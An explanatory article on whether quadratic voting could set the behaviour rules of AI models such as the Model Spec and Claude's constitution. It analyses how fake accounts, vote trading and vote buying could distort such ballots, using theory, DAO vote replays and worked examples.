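# Manipulation and collusion in quadratic voting on AI model behaviour rules

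## How quadratic voting works and how it could set rules for an AI model

In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits and can cast several votes on the same question, but v votes require v² credits. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the method in 2012. It addresses a weakness of majority rule, which gives a voter who barely cares the same weight as one who cares a great deal. Legislators in Colorado have since used it to rank bills competing for money, and Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used a related formula to distribute grants.

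Researchers, notably in a project called Inclusive.AI, have also tried using quadratic ballots to decide how an AI model should respond to its users. AI developers now write long documents on this, with names such as "model specification" or "constitution". Some companies, governments and campaign groups would have reason to rig a public vote on these model behaviour rules. Whether quadratic voting is suitable therefore depends a good deal on how well it resists fake accounts and real voters who coordinate or sell their votes.

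### The cost rule and the reason for a square

Suppose each voter has 100 credits and a list of proposed rules. A voter who cares about only one rule can cast 10 votes on it, since 10² is 100. A voter who cares equally about four rules can cast 5 votes on each, since 4 × 5² is also 100. The second voter casts 20 votes in all and the first only 10, because each extra vote on the same rule takes more credits than the one before. The first vote on a rule takes 1 credit, the second takes 3, the third 5, and the tenth 19.

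Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, explain why the total price should be the square of the number of votes bought. A voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. Its worth is the chance that it changes the result, multiplied by how much she cares about the result. Under this rule, the price of each additional vote rises by the same amount each time, so a voter who cares three times as much as another buys three times as many votes.

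Let 2u be the value in credits that a voter places on getting her preferred result instead of the other one, and let p be the chance that one extra vote decides the matter. She chooses the number of votes v that maximizes 2puv − v², which is v = pu. If p is the same for everybody, the votes on each side add up to p/2 times the total value on that side, so the side with the higher total wins.

Other prices lose this property. If v votes cost v to the power a, the number of votes a person buys grows with u to the power 1/(a − 1). If four people each want a rule at strength 1 and one person opposes it at strength 3, the supporters care more in total, 4 against 3, and they win under quadratic voting. With a flatter price (a = 1.5), votes grow with the square of strength, and the opponent wins 9 to 4. If there are only two supporters, the opponent has the stronger total claim, 3 against 2. But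 with a steeper price (a = 3), votes grow with the square root of strength, and the supporters win 2 to about 1.7. As a falls towards 1, the most intense voter comes to decide everything, and as a rises without limit, everyone ends up buying one vote, which is majority rule. Lalley and Weyl proved that the square is the only price that gives the right answer for every combination of strengths.

That proof treats p as a number on which all voters agree. In a companion analysis, Lalley and Weyl dropped this simplification and let voters reason about one another. They assumed that each voter's values are drawn independently from the same known distribution, and that each voter acts alone and in her own interest. Under these assumptions, the welfare lost through wrong decisions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of voters N grows. The model also assumes that the N voters are N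 different people, each with one budget. Lalley and Weyl called high-stakes political uses "far more speculative" and advised against them without further experiments at a smaller scale.

A single ballot with 100 credits also departs from the theory. Lalley and Weyl imagine a long series of decisions, so a voter can save unspent credits for later. On a one-off ballot, leftover credits are worthless, so everyone has reason to spend them all. The votes then show how much a person cares about one rule compared with the other rules on the list, but much less about how much she cares compared with other people, because someone with passionate views on every rule has the same 100 credits as someone with mild ones.

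### Votes for money, for tokens and for equal credits

Three quite different schemes go by the name of quadratic voting, and evidence about one often does not carry over to another.

In 2012, Weyl proposed what he called "Quadratic Vote Buying", in which a person who wanted v votes would pay v² in cash, according to *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018). The obvious objection is that $100 is trivial to some voters and a week's food to others. Lalley and Weyl later built their version around an artificial currency, "voice credits", and noted that relying on real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal.

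A token-weighted ballot gives each account votes equal to the square root of the tokens it holds. It is a natural fit for a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that governs shared funds or software by votes recorded on a blockchain. A holder of 10,000 tokens has 100 votes and a holder of 100 tokens has 10, so a hundredfold gap in wealth becomes a tenfold gap in votes. But voters keep their tokens. Lalley and Weyl's argument for quadratic voting depends on voters giving up something they value for each vote, and without that payment a large vote reflects large holdings more than strong feeling.

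An equal-credit ballot gives every accepted voter the same number of credits, like the 100 in the example above. It is the natural choice for a public vote on model behaviour rules, because few people would accept the rich having more say over what a chatbot tells everyone. But since every accepted account gets credits, a person with several accounts would have more influence, so the organiser has to know that each account belongs to a different person.

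### Quadratic funding

Much of the real-world evidence on manipulation comes from a cousin of the voting method. Quadratic funding shares out a subsidy among projects according to the donations they attract. Buterin and colleagues set a project's total, F, at the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that n donors gave. If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one donor gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives $100 with no subsidy at all. A sponsor with a limited pot can scale the totals down and use the formula only to set each project's share.

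The formula is meant to correct free riding. A person who gives to a public good, such as free software, enjoys only a small part of the benefit and so tends to give too little. The formula makes up the shortfall and subsidises small gifts from many people most heavily. Buterin and colleagues showed that under standard economic assumptions it leads to the best possible level of funding. They explicitly assumed that the organiser can verifiably identify citizens and tell them apart, an assumption mostly left unstated in the voting papers. They treated collusion as a separate problem.

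In quadratic voting, an extra person who casts one vote adds one vote. In quadratic funding, an extra donor also raises the match on everyone else's gift, so one more $1 donor to a project with 100 $1 donors lifts its total from $10,000 to $10,201. Losses to fake accounts in a funding round are therefore a poor direct guide to how much the same accounts would affect a vote, although the methods of faking them may be identical.

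### The attacks

In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation takes part through many accounts that pass as different people. If every account gets the same number of credits, each extra account gives the attacker another full budget.

Collusion occurs when real, distinct voters coordinate their ballots to gain influence they would not have separately. Vote trading is a form of collusion in which voters agree to support each other's favourite options. One voter might back a medical advice rule he is indifferent to because another has promised to back his preferred rule on political questions.

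Vote buying means paying or rewarding a real voter to cast a ballot in a given way. Weyl's "Quadratic Vote Buying" describes a different practice, in which voters openly pay the organiser for extra votes of their own.

### Who writes the rules today

AI companies write the rules for their own models. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and published the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec is based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those limits. OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and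 that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs.

Anthropic published the current constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and credits contributors inside and outside Anthropic. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a critical essay, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the text and "can rewrite it tomorrow". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued its own rulebook in September 2026.

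So far, the public has only advised on the rules for AI models. The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 US adults used Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and agree with, disagree with or pass on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or 34 per person, according to Anthropic (2023). Staff condensed the results into 75 principles and trained a model on them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reported that the public's principles and the company's own constitution overlapped by roughly 50% in their values. The model trained on the public's principles did as well on tests of mathematics and language as one trained on the company's constitution, and showed less bias on nine social dimensions.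 It remained an experiment and was closed to the public, according to the news site Democracy Technologies.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but the organisers required more than a majority. They left out the statement that AI "should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" for lack of consensus, although 56% were in favour and 25% against. They left out a second statement, on historical injustices, for the same reason, at 58% to 27%. The data also could not show how strongly anybody felt. The 25% who opposed the first statement might have been appalled or only mildly doubtful, and their Polis votes would look the same. Quadratic voting is meant to measure that strength of feeling.

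OpenAI ran its main exercise two years later. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, reviewed them internally, and adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI also named as a limitation that people judged each behaviour in isolation and never had to weigh one principle against another. Voting with a fixed budget of credits would force them to make those trade-offs.

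The exercises of 2026 have been larger or more varied, but looser. In March Anthropic published a study, listed on its *Societal Impacts* team page, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described what they want from AI and what they fear. In May Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described dialogues with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. Constantin notes that, with the October Model Spec, OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. Frazier (2026) proposes a more formal body, a People's AI Constitution Council of randomly selected citizens, which does not yet exist.

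None of these developer exercises used quadratic voting. Participants agreed or disagreed, ranked responses, gave interviews or sent comments. The quadratic ballots on AI behaviour have come from research projects such as Inclusive.AI. As of early December 2026, no leading developer has bound itself to the result of any public vote on its model's rules, quadratic or otherwise. For now, an attacker who captured such a vote would still have to get the result past the company's own reviewers.

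### A sample ballot

A developer that held a vote would probably start with its defaults. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI said that the higher a rule stood in this hierarchy, the less likely it was to adopt a public proposal about it. People can disagree about which level a rule belongs at. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions down to a level that users can override, a change Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

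The ballot below is invented, but its subjects are real. The first, second and sixth rules adapt examples from Shiller and Lee's reading-group handout in *Amending the Constitution*. The third is the statement that divided Anthropic's participants, and the fourth and fifth concern areas where OpenAI's participants departed from the Model Spec. Four voters have 100 credits each. A plus sign marks votes for a rule, and a minus sign marks votes against it. A rule passes if its total is above zero.

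| Proposed default for the model | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Voter D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When someone asks a political question, give a reasoned view and label it as the model's own | 0 | +5 | 0 | −4 | +1 |
| Refuse a request only if it would cause direct, concrete harm | −3 | +5 | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | 0 | −5 | +10 | −4 | +1 |
| Write erotic fiction for adults who ask for it | −9 | +5 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
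| Say plainly when a claim is pseudoscience | +3 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +7 |
| Keep answers short unless the user asks for detail | +1 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Credits spent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | |

Voter D has 2 credits left, too few to buy another vote on any rule. The result differs from a head count on three of the six rules. The first rule has one supporter and one opponent, so it would tie and fail in a head count, but it passes here because Voter B cast 5 votes for it and Voter D cast 4 against. The third rule passes with one supporter and two opponents because Voter C spent all their credits on 10 votes for it. The fourth fails although two of the three people who voted on it were in favour. Lalley and Weyl intended the method to work this way, provided that Voter C is one person with a strong conviction. The column would look the same if C were someone else's second account or had taken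 money for those 10 votes.

Shiller and Lee advise attaching a test prompt to every proposed rule, which is a question the model should answer differently once the rule is in force. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a rule can win a vote and be added to the text without changing the model's answers much. With a test prompt, the people who voted for short answers could at least check whether they got them.

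## What fake accounts gain: proofs and replayed votes

On a token-weighted ballot, an account that holds w tokens casts √w votes. If the owner divides the tokens equally among n accounts, each account holds w/n tokens and casts √(w/n) votes. Together they cast

n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

so the owner has multiplied her votes by √n without buying a single token. A holder of 100 tokens has 10 votes if she keeps them in one account. In 25 accounts of 4 tokens each, she has 2 votes per account and 50 in all. If accounts were free and could hold any fraction of a token, she could go on dividing forever and her votes would grow without limit.

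When each token carries one vote, splitting tokens across accounts gains nothing, because 100 tokens carry 100 votes however they are divided. Under the square-root rule, the first token in an account adds 1 vote and the hundredth adds only about 0.05. Moving that hundredth token to an empty account raises its contribution from about 0.05 votes to 1. The rule is used to discount large holdings, and a holder can avoid that discount by splitting her tokens across accounts.

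Jump Crypto (2022), a cryptocurrency firm that supports square-root voting, presented it as a middle path between ignoring strength of feeling and letting it count without limit, provided someone can stop voters from creating multiple identities. Otherwise, a voter can get 10 times the influence with 10 times the tokens, instead of 100 times, by spreading them over 10 times as many accounts.

*Voting with Time Commitment for Decentralized Governance* shows that no formula that weights votes by tokens alone can resist both Sybil attacks and domination by the wealthy. If splitting tokens across accounts never gains votes, an account with 100 tokens must have at least as many votes as 100 accounts with one token each. Such a formula favours the wealthy at least as much as one vote per token does.

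### What fees change

Accounts are not free in practice. Every transaction on a blockchain carries a fee, so an attacker with 5,000 accounts pays far more in fees than an honest voter with one. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, examined whether such costs could make quadratic voting safe without any check on identity. ("Concave" describes a curve that flattens as it rises, as the square root does.)

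Bennett and colleagues considered an attacker with a budget of *a* tokens. She pays *p* once to prepare the attack, then *s* to move tokens into each new account and *v* to vote from it. An account may also need a minimum balance, *m*, before it can vote. Her only aim is to cast as many votes as possible. They deliberately left out what she would gain by winning, because someone who wants to destroy an organisation does not care what its tokens will be worth afterwards.

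Their most general theorem covers every rule that calculates votes from an account's balance alone. If an account with k tokens gets any votes, an attacker with a tokens can fill about a/k such accounts, so her votes grow at least in proportion to her budget. Fees raise the cost of each account from k to k + s + v, but she can still afford twice as many accounts with twice the budget. The theorem even applies to a rule that resembles one person, one vote by giving one vote to every account with at least 100 tokens and no more to larger ones. Under that rule, a holder of 10,000 tokens could open 100 accounts and cast close to 100 votes.

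Under the square-root rule, an attacker gets the most votes by dividing her tokens evenly among her accounts. If she puts 90 tokens in one account and 10 in another, she has about 12.6 votes, but with 50 in each she has about 14.1. An even split is best because moving a small amount from a larger balance to a smaller one adds more votes than it removes.

She also has to choose the number of accounts. Let c = s + v be the total fee per account, and ignore the one-off cost p. An account that holds w tokens uses up w + c tokens of her budget and casts √w votes, so she gets √w/(w + c) votes for each token of budget. That ratio is highest when w = c, which means that she should leave in each account exactly as much as she pays in fees for it. Each account then takes 2c tokens from the budget, she can afford a/(2c) accounts, and each casts √c votes:

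(a/2c) × √c = a/(2√c)

A voter with a budget of 100 tokens opens 5,000 accounts at a fee of 0.01 tokens each. She spends 50 tokens on fees and puts 0.01 tokens in each account, enough for a tenth of a vote. This gives her 500 votes in total, compared with 10 if she had kept all her tokens in one account.

The table extends the example to larger budgets and a higher fee. The column for a single account leaves out its one small fee.

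| Budget in tokens | Votes in one account | Votes after splitting, fee 0.01 | Votes after splitting, fee 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 250 |
| 400 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 gives an honest holder 10 times the votes, but it gives an attacker who splits her tokens across fake accounts 100 times the votes, whatever the fee. Quadrupling the fee halves the attacker's votes at every budget, but a large holder who splits still gets votes in proportion to her tokens, as she would in an ordinary token-weighted ballot.

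A fee high enough to stop a particular attacker would also exclude many honest voters. By the same arithmetic, two accounts yield more votes than one whenever the fee per account is less than a third of the budget. To stop a holder of 100 tokens from splitting them, the organiser would have to charge more than 33 tokens per account, and nobody with fewer than 33 tokens could vote. Minimum balances have a similar drawback. If an account must hold at least 1 token, an attacker with 100 tokens can open only 99 accounts and gets 99 votes instead of 500. That is still almost 10 times what she would get with one account, and nobody with less than a token can vote.

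Stronger discounts on wealth increase the gain from fake accounts. Some designers have proposed rules flatter than the square root, such as the fourth root. Under that rule, 100 tokens in one account give about 3.2 votes, but an attacker who splits them across many accounts, paying a fee of 0.01 per account, can get about 1,800. Splitting multiplies her votes by about 570, compared with 50 under the square root.

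Honest holders could split their tokens too. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a summary for general readers from Circle, where Bennett and colleagues work, argues that they usually will not, because the best split uses up so much in fees. An attacker who expects to empty a treasury can accept losing half her budget to fees, but a member who wants to keep her tokens has much less reason to. If all the large holders did split, they would pay heavy fees to restore one vote per token.

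### Replaying 50 votes

To find out what this would mean in money, Bennett and colleagues took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs. ENS runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, Compound a lending service and Uniswap an exchange. Arbitrum and ZKsync are networks built on Ethereum that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself. All five count one vote per token.

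For each proposal, they took the number of tokens behind every address that had voted and recalculated its votes under the square-root rule. They then calculated the budget an attacker would need to match the total by splitting tokens across accounts. They used the token price and transaction fees on the day of the proposal's creation, and assumed that preparing the attack cost nothing beyond the fees for each account. They repeated the calculation for one vote per token and for two flatter rules, a logarithm and the fourth root. The table gives the average budget for each DAO.

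| DAO | One vote per token | Square root | Reduction under the square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times | $1,300 |

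For Uniswap, an attacker would need $302.6 million of tokens to match the other voters under one vote per token, but about $74,900 under quadratic voting. The gap is wide because the square root shrinks the votes of large honest holders, while the attacker avoids this by splitting tokens across many accounts. For example, a holder with a million tokens in one account has 1,000 votes under quadratic voting. If each account carries a fee of 0.01 tokens, an attacker with 200 tokens can match her by using 10,000 accounts. Under one vote per token, the attacker would need a million tokens.

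Bennett and colleagues also measured how much of the attacker's power comes from splitting alone. The same $74,900 of Uniswap tokens in a single account would give only 1/259 of the votes she needs. Under the formula above, a gain of 259 times implies roughly 130,000 accounts, each holding about 28 cents' worth of tokens and costing about the same in fees. This figure is rough because it rests on averages over ten proposals. A program could open the accounts and vote from them, but so many new accounts with identical balances might be noticed on a public ledger.

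The replay is a calculation on past votes, not a real attack, and it assumes that honest voters would not have changed their behaviour. Bennett and colleagues point out that a visible attack might lead more people to vote in the organisation's defence, raising the attacker's cost, but they think the attacker would keep an overwhelming advantage. The arithmetic supports this, because the cost rises in proportion to the honest votes. If turnout on Uniswap rose tenfold and the new voters had similar holdings, the attack would cost about $749,000, still a small fraction of $302.6 million.

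Delegation probably makes the attack look cheaper than it would be. In ENS, Compound and Uniswap, holders must assign their tokens to an address before anyone can vote with them, and many assign them to a representative. If 1,000 people with 1,000 tokens each choose the same representative, the square-root rule gives that address 1,000 votes. If they voted separately, they would have more than 31,000 votes, about 32 times as many. A DAO that actually used quadratic voting would give its members good reason to cast their own votes, and the attacker would then have more votes to match. A correction of the size in this example would narrow the gaps in the table but not close them.

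Another simplification, by contrast, overstates how many votes the attacker needs. In the replay, she has to match everyone who took part, including people who might have agreed with her. On a contested proposal, she would need only enough votes to change the result.

People try to take over DAOs by acquiring votes. Bennett and colleagues recount that in November 2023 someone bought tokens in Indexed Finance and used them to propose taking control of the contract that carries out its decisions. Members narrowly blocked the attempt. The attacker had to buy that voting power on the market, but under a square-root rule could have multiplied it by opening accounts.

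There is less evidence on how often DAO voters use several accounts. DuPont (2024), in *New Online Communities*, trained a neural network on voting records from Snapshot, a platform that many DAOs use, and merged accounts that behaved very similarly, which reduced the number of apparent voters by 2–5%. However, similar behaviour is weak evidence of common ownership, because two people who follow the same advice would also look alike. The figure also does not show how many accounts people would open if splitting brought them more votes.

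Bennett and colleagues conclude that token-weighted quadratic voting needs some check on identity, because costs per account only change the slope. Their theorem is sound, and the replay's margins are wide enough that its simplifications don't change the result. Together, they seem to establish the conclusion for open token votes with no identity check.

### When voters pay for each vote

Splitting also helps when voters buy their votes from the organiser with money, as in Weyl's original proposal. One person pays v² for v votes. If she poses as L people who each buy v/L votes, she pays L × (v/L)² = v²/L in total, so twelve identities reduce the price to a twelfth.

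*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimates how many identities a person would need to do real damage to a large vote. It assumes the worst case, in which the cheat has the most extreme views in the electorate. In a population the size of California's, and with a particular assumption about how common extreme views are, one to two dozen identities would be enough if nobody suspected fraud. If the other voters knew about the fraud, the cheat would need hundreds of thousands, because those voters would expect a closer result and buy more votes, and the cheat would have to outbid them.

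Weyl considered the larger-scale fraud far too big to escape the authorities, and thought even the smaller fraud would probably be detected because it required large purchases. He did not prove these results rigorously, but was at least 90% confident in them. The lower estimate is more worrying for an online vote, where a dozen accounts are not many. The higher estimate also depends on honest voters being able to spend more when they sense a threat. On an equal-credit ballot, a voter who has used her 100 credits can defend one rule only by taking votes away from another.

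### Fresh budgets on an equal-credit ballot

When all voters have equal credits, nobody has a large holding to divide. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*. They looked at Optimism, a DAO that rewards projects for work they have already done. Its first round used quadratic voting among selected members, called badgeholders. Yu and colleagues modelled the voters as a fixed group who each had the same number of tokens and could not spread them over several accounts. They concluded that token-splitting Sybil attacks were not a concern there.

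That protection comes from the closed list of voters. A public vote on model behaviour rules would have no such list. An attacker would also gain more from each extra account than a token holder does, because each account would give her new credits, while a token holder only splits the tokens she already has. If every account gets B credits and she puts them all on one rule, k accounts cast k√B votes.

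The next table compares this with splitting tokens. It leaves out fees and the cost of getting an account accepted.

| Number of accounts | Votes from 100 tokens, split equally | Votes when every account gets 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

With 100 accounts, the token holder has 10 times her original votes, and the attacker on the equal-credit ballot has 100 times. Eventually, another account costs the token holder more in fees than the added votes are worth. On the equal-credit ballot, the hundredth account adds 10 votes, as many as the second, so the attacker gains from opening another as long as 10 more votes are worth the price of getting it accepted.

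Because of that price, the dollar figures from the DAO replay do not carry over to an equal-credit ballot. The $74,900 for Uniswap depends on token prices, Ethereum fees and how large holders spread their tokens over addresses, none of which matters on such a ballot. If an accepted fake account costs $1, $74,900 buys 749,000 votes on a single rule. If each account costs $100, it buys 7,490. The attacker's votes grow in proportion to her money in both cases, but an organiser can greatly reduce the number of votes each dollar buys by making accounts harder to fake. Unlike a fee in tokens, a good identity check can do this without charging honest voters, although it may turn some of them away.

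The number of fake accounts an attacker needs also depends on how many honest voters there are and how they divide their credits. Suppose that 1,000 honest voters, about as many as took part in Collective Constitutional AI, each cast 5 votes on each of four rules. Even if they all opposed the attacker on one of those rules, she could match their 5,000 votes with 500 fake accounts that spent all their credits on it. In a simple head count, she would need 1,000 accounts. If the honest voters divided their credits among 25 rules, they would cast only 2 votes each per rule, and she would need 200 accounts. Quadratic voting deliberately lets a sincere voter with a single concern gain influence by concentrating credits this way, but fake accounts let one person do it hundreds of times.

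An attacker who wants to change several rules would do better to spread each account's votes across all of them. Suppose she has 100 accounts and four target rules. If she assigns 25 accounts to each rule, she gets 250 votes on each. If every account casts 5 votes on all four rules, she gets 500 on each, because an account's first votes on a rule take the fewest tokens, which is also why an even split of tokens works best. Her accounts would then look like those of ordinary voters with four concerns, and an organiser who searched only for accounts that had put everything on one rule would miss them.

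## What real voters gain by trading or selling votes: the theory

Even if an organiser kept out every fake account, real people could coordinate their ballots. Each extra vote a person casts on a rule costs more credits than the last, so a given number of votes costs less when several people split it. One person spends 81 credits to cast nine votes on a rule, while nine people casting one vote each spend 9 credits in total.

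If nine people each care a little about a rule and cast one vote each, the method is working as intended and nobody has colluded. Collusion occurs when one person who cares a great deal gets eight others to cast votes they would not have cast on their own. Voters on an equal-credit ballot cannot hand over their credits, so she has to offer the others something else in return, such as money or support for a rule they care about.

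### Trading and buying

Suppose that k voters have T credits each, and each has a different favourite rule. A voter who spends everything on her own favourite casts √T votes on it. If the k voters agree to support all k favourites equally, each of them spends T/k credits on every rule and casts √(T/k) votes there. Each favourite then receives

k × √(T/k) = √(kT)

votes. Four voters with 100 credits each would spend 25 credits on each of the four rules. Every rule would get 5 votes from each of them, or 20 in all, instead of the 10 that its own supporter could give it. In their study of Optimism's funding rounds, Yu and colleagues proved the case of two voters, who each gain a factor of √2, or about 41%. As when tokens are spread over several accounts, an even split works best.

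Vote buying works best when the buyer buys a few votes from each of many people. A voter who spends all 100 of her credits on one rule casts 10 votes. To cast 100 votes alone, she would need 10,000 credits. But if she pays 100 people who would have spent nothing on that rule to spend one credit each on it, she gets 100 votes.

Each seller gives up very little. Someone with 5 votes on each of four rules has spent all 100 credits. If she goes from 5 votes to 4 on one rule, she frees 9 credits, enough for 3 votes on the buyer's rule. A voter with a credit or two left over gives up nothing. The rest of each seller's ballot can be sincere, so the 100 ballots need not have anything else in common.

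### Deals that cost nobody anything

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, looked for deals that leave no member worse off. They noted that Weyl's work on collusion lets a group maximise its members' combined benefit even if some members lose. Under their stricter definition, every option must keep the same total, no member may spend more credits, and at least one must spend fewer. The members can then use the saved credits to win something else.

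Members of a group can make one such deal whenever they have voted on opposite sides of the same question. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, five people use 157 credits to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, for a total of 3. Most of those votes cancel out, so the five could instead cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, which gives the same total but uses only 5 credits.

Voters can still swap votes when everyone in the group agrees about the direction of each vote. In another of their examples, one voter casts 6, 5 and −4 votes on three options, and a second casts 10, 1 and −1. If the first changes to 7, 4 and −3 and the second to 9, 2 and −2, every total stays the same, but the first voter uses 74 credits instead of 77 and the second uses 89 instead of 102. The second voter saves more because she gives up her tenth vote on the first option, which took 19 credits. Georgescu and colleagues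 proved a general condition under which such swaps exist and expect almost all real groups to meet it, because people's priorities rarely match exactly.

On the sample ballot with Voters A to D, one deal could change two of the six results. The rule on political views would still pass by one vote if Voter B cast a single vote for it and Voter D abstained. That would free 24 credits for B and 16 for D.

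| Proposed default | Total before the deal | What B and D change | Total after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a reasoned political view | +1, passes | B from +5 to +1, D from −4 to 0 | +1, passes |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | +1, passes | D from −4 to −5 | 0, fails |
| Write erotic fiction for adults | −1, fails | B from +5 to +7 | +1, passes |

B and D both wanted these outcomes on the second and third rules in the table. The deal would defeat the two largest votes on the ballot, A's 9 against erotic fiction and C's 10 for marginalised communities, without B or D exceeding their budgets.

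Voter D could also break the deal by spending one credit on a vote against the political rule. That vote would bring the rule's total to 0 and defeat it, and D would still benefit from everything B had done.

### Why secret ballots make pacts fragile

The same temptation exists in a simple trade. Suppose two voters with 100 credits each agree to split them evenly between their own favourite and the other's. If both comply, each favourite gets 14.1 votes. If one of them secretly puts all her credits on her own favourite, it gets 10 votes from her and 7.1 from her partner, or 17.1 in total. Her partner's favourite gets only 7.1, less than the 10 he could have given it alone. If both cheat, each favourite gets 10, the same as with no deal.

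Each of them therefore gets more votes for their own favourite by cheating, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If they can see each other's ballots, they can punish a cheat or refuse to deal with her again. Secret ballots prevent this because neither can check how the other voted. Someone who buys votes likewise cannot tell whether the sellers voted as agreed. Georgescu and colleagues regard complete secrecy, in which voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to, as the main defence against collusion.

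Larger pacts can survive some cheating. The table shows what happens when every member has 100 credits and a different favourite, and one member cheats.

| Voters in the pact | Votes per favourite if all comply | Votes for the cheat's favourite | Votes for each honest member's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 25 | 50 | 58 | 48 |
| 100 | 100 | 109 | 99 |

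With four members, the honest ones still have 15 votes each after one of them cheats, more than the 10 they would have had alone. With 100 members, the honest ones do better than they would alone as long as there are at least 11 of them. A cheater still gets more votes by cheating, so a pact among purely selfish people would fail. But many people keep promises that nobody can check, and a large pact needs only some members who do. Cheating may also be pointless, because a voter whose favourite is going to pass with 14 votes gains nothing by getting it 17.

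Pacts are easier to sustain when votes are repeated, because a voter who cheats this year may find no partners next year. Yu and colleagues argue that collusion is a real danger when the same people vote in every round, and recommend rotating the voters. But partners can retaliate only if they find out who cheated, which is easier in a committee of ten, where the published totals reveal a lot, than among thousands of strangers.

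Yu and colleagues also simulated pacts between two voters in a funding round with 133 voters and 374 projects, repeated 10,000 times with randomly generated preferences. The pacts barely changed the overall distribution of votes, scoring between 0.013 and 0.018 on a scale where 0 means no change. An attack by voters on a system that averages everyone's allocations scored between 0.4 and 0.5. Yu and colleagues concluded that quadratic voting resists collusion well. However, two voters out of 133 could hardly have moved the distribution much, and the score combines all 374 projects, so it can be tiny even if one project gained a lot. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about what a pact of 20 or 30 people with a few targets could achieve.

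### Weyl's estimate of how many colluders it would take

Weyl estimated how large a colluding group would have to be to spoil a big vote. He used the model from his analysis of fake identities, in which voters pay money for their votes. Colluders buy more votes because they take each other's interests into account. In a group of ten people with the same preference, each vote benefits all ten, so each person should buy ten times as many votes as she would on her own.

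Weyl again assumed the worst case, in which the colluders are the most extreme people on the side that ought to lose, know how strongly each of them feels, and act in their common interest. He matched the numbers to California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage.

| Situation | Colluders needed to do real damage |
|---|---|
| Nobody suspects them, and they all keep the agreement | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody suspects them, but members cheat when it pays | Nearly 100 |
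| Other voters know that such a group may exist | About 1,000 |

Weyl acknowledged that three to seven people could easily conspire without anyone noticing. He relied on conspirators cheating each other, and on other voters reacting, to make collusion harder.

When the two sides are almost equally strong, each colluder can always gain by buying fewer votes than she promised and letting the others pay. When one side is clearly stronger, such cheating is a weaker safeguard against collusion, because the group has to buy enough votes to overturn the expected result, and once some members have bought half of them, the others have good reason to buy the rest. A group can hold together if it is large enough that each member's share is worth paying for, which in Weyl's example means nearly 100 people. He thought a group of that size might struggle to hide from the authorities, since the most likely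 members would be wealthy and known for their opinions.

The other safeguard is that members of the public buy more votes if they suspect collusion, just as they would if they suspected fake identities. If the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage colluded and the public knew this might happen, the expected loss would be about 0.5%, compared with 0.058% without collusion. On this scale, 0% means that every decision produces as much total benefit as possible, and 100% means that every decision goes the wrong way.

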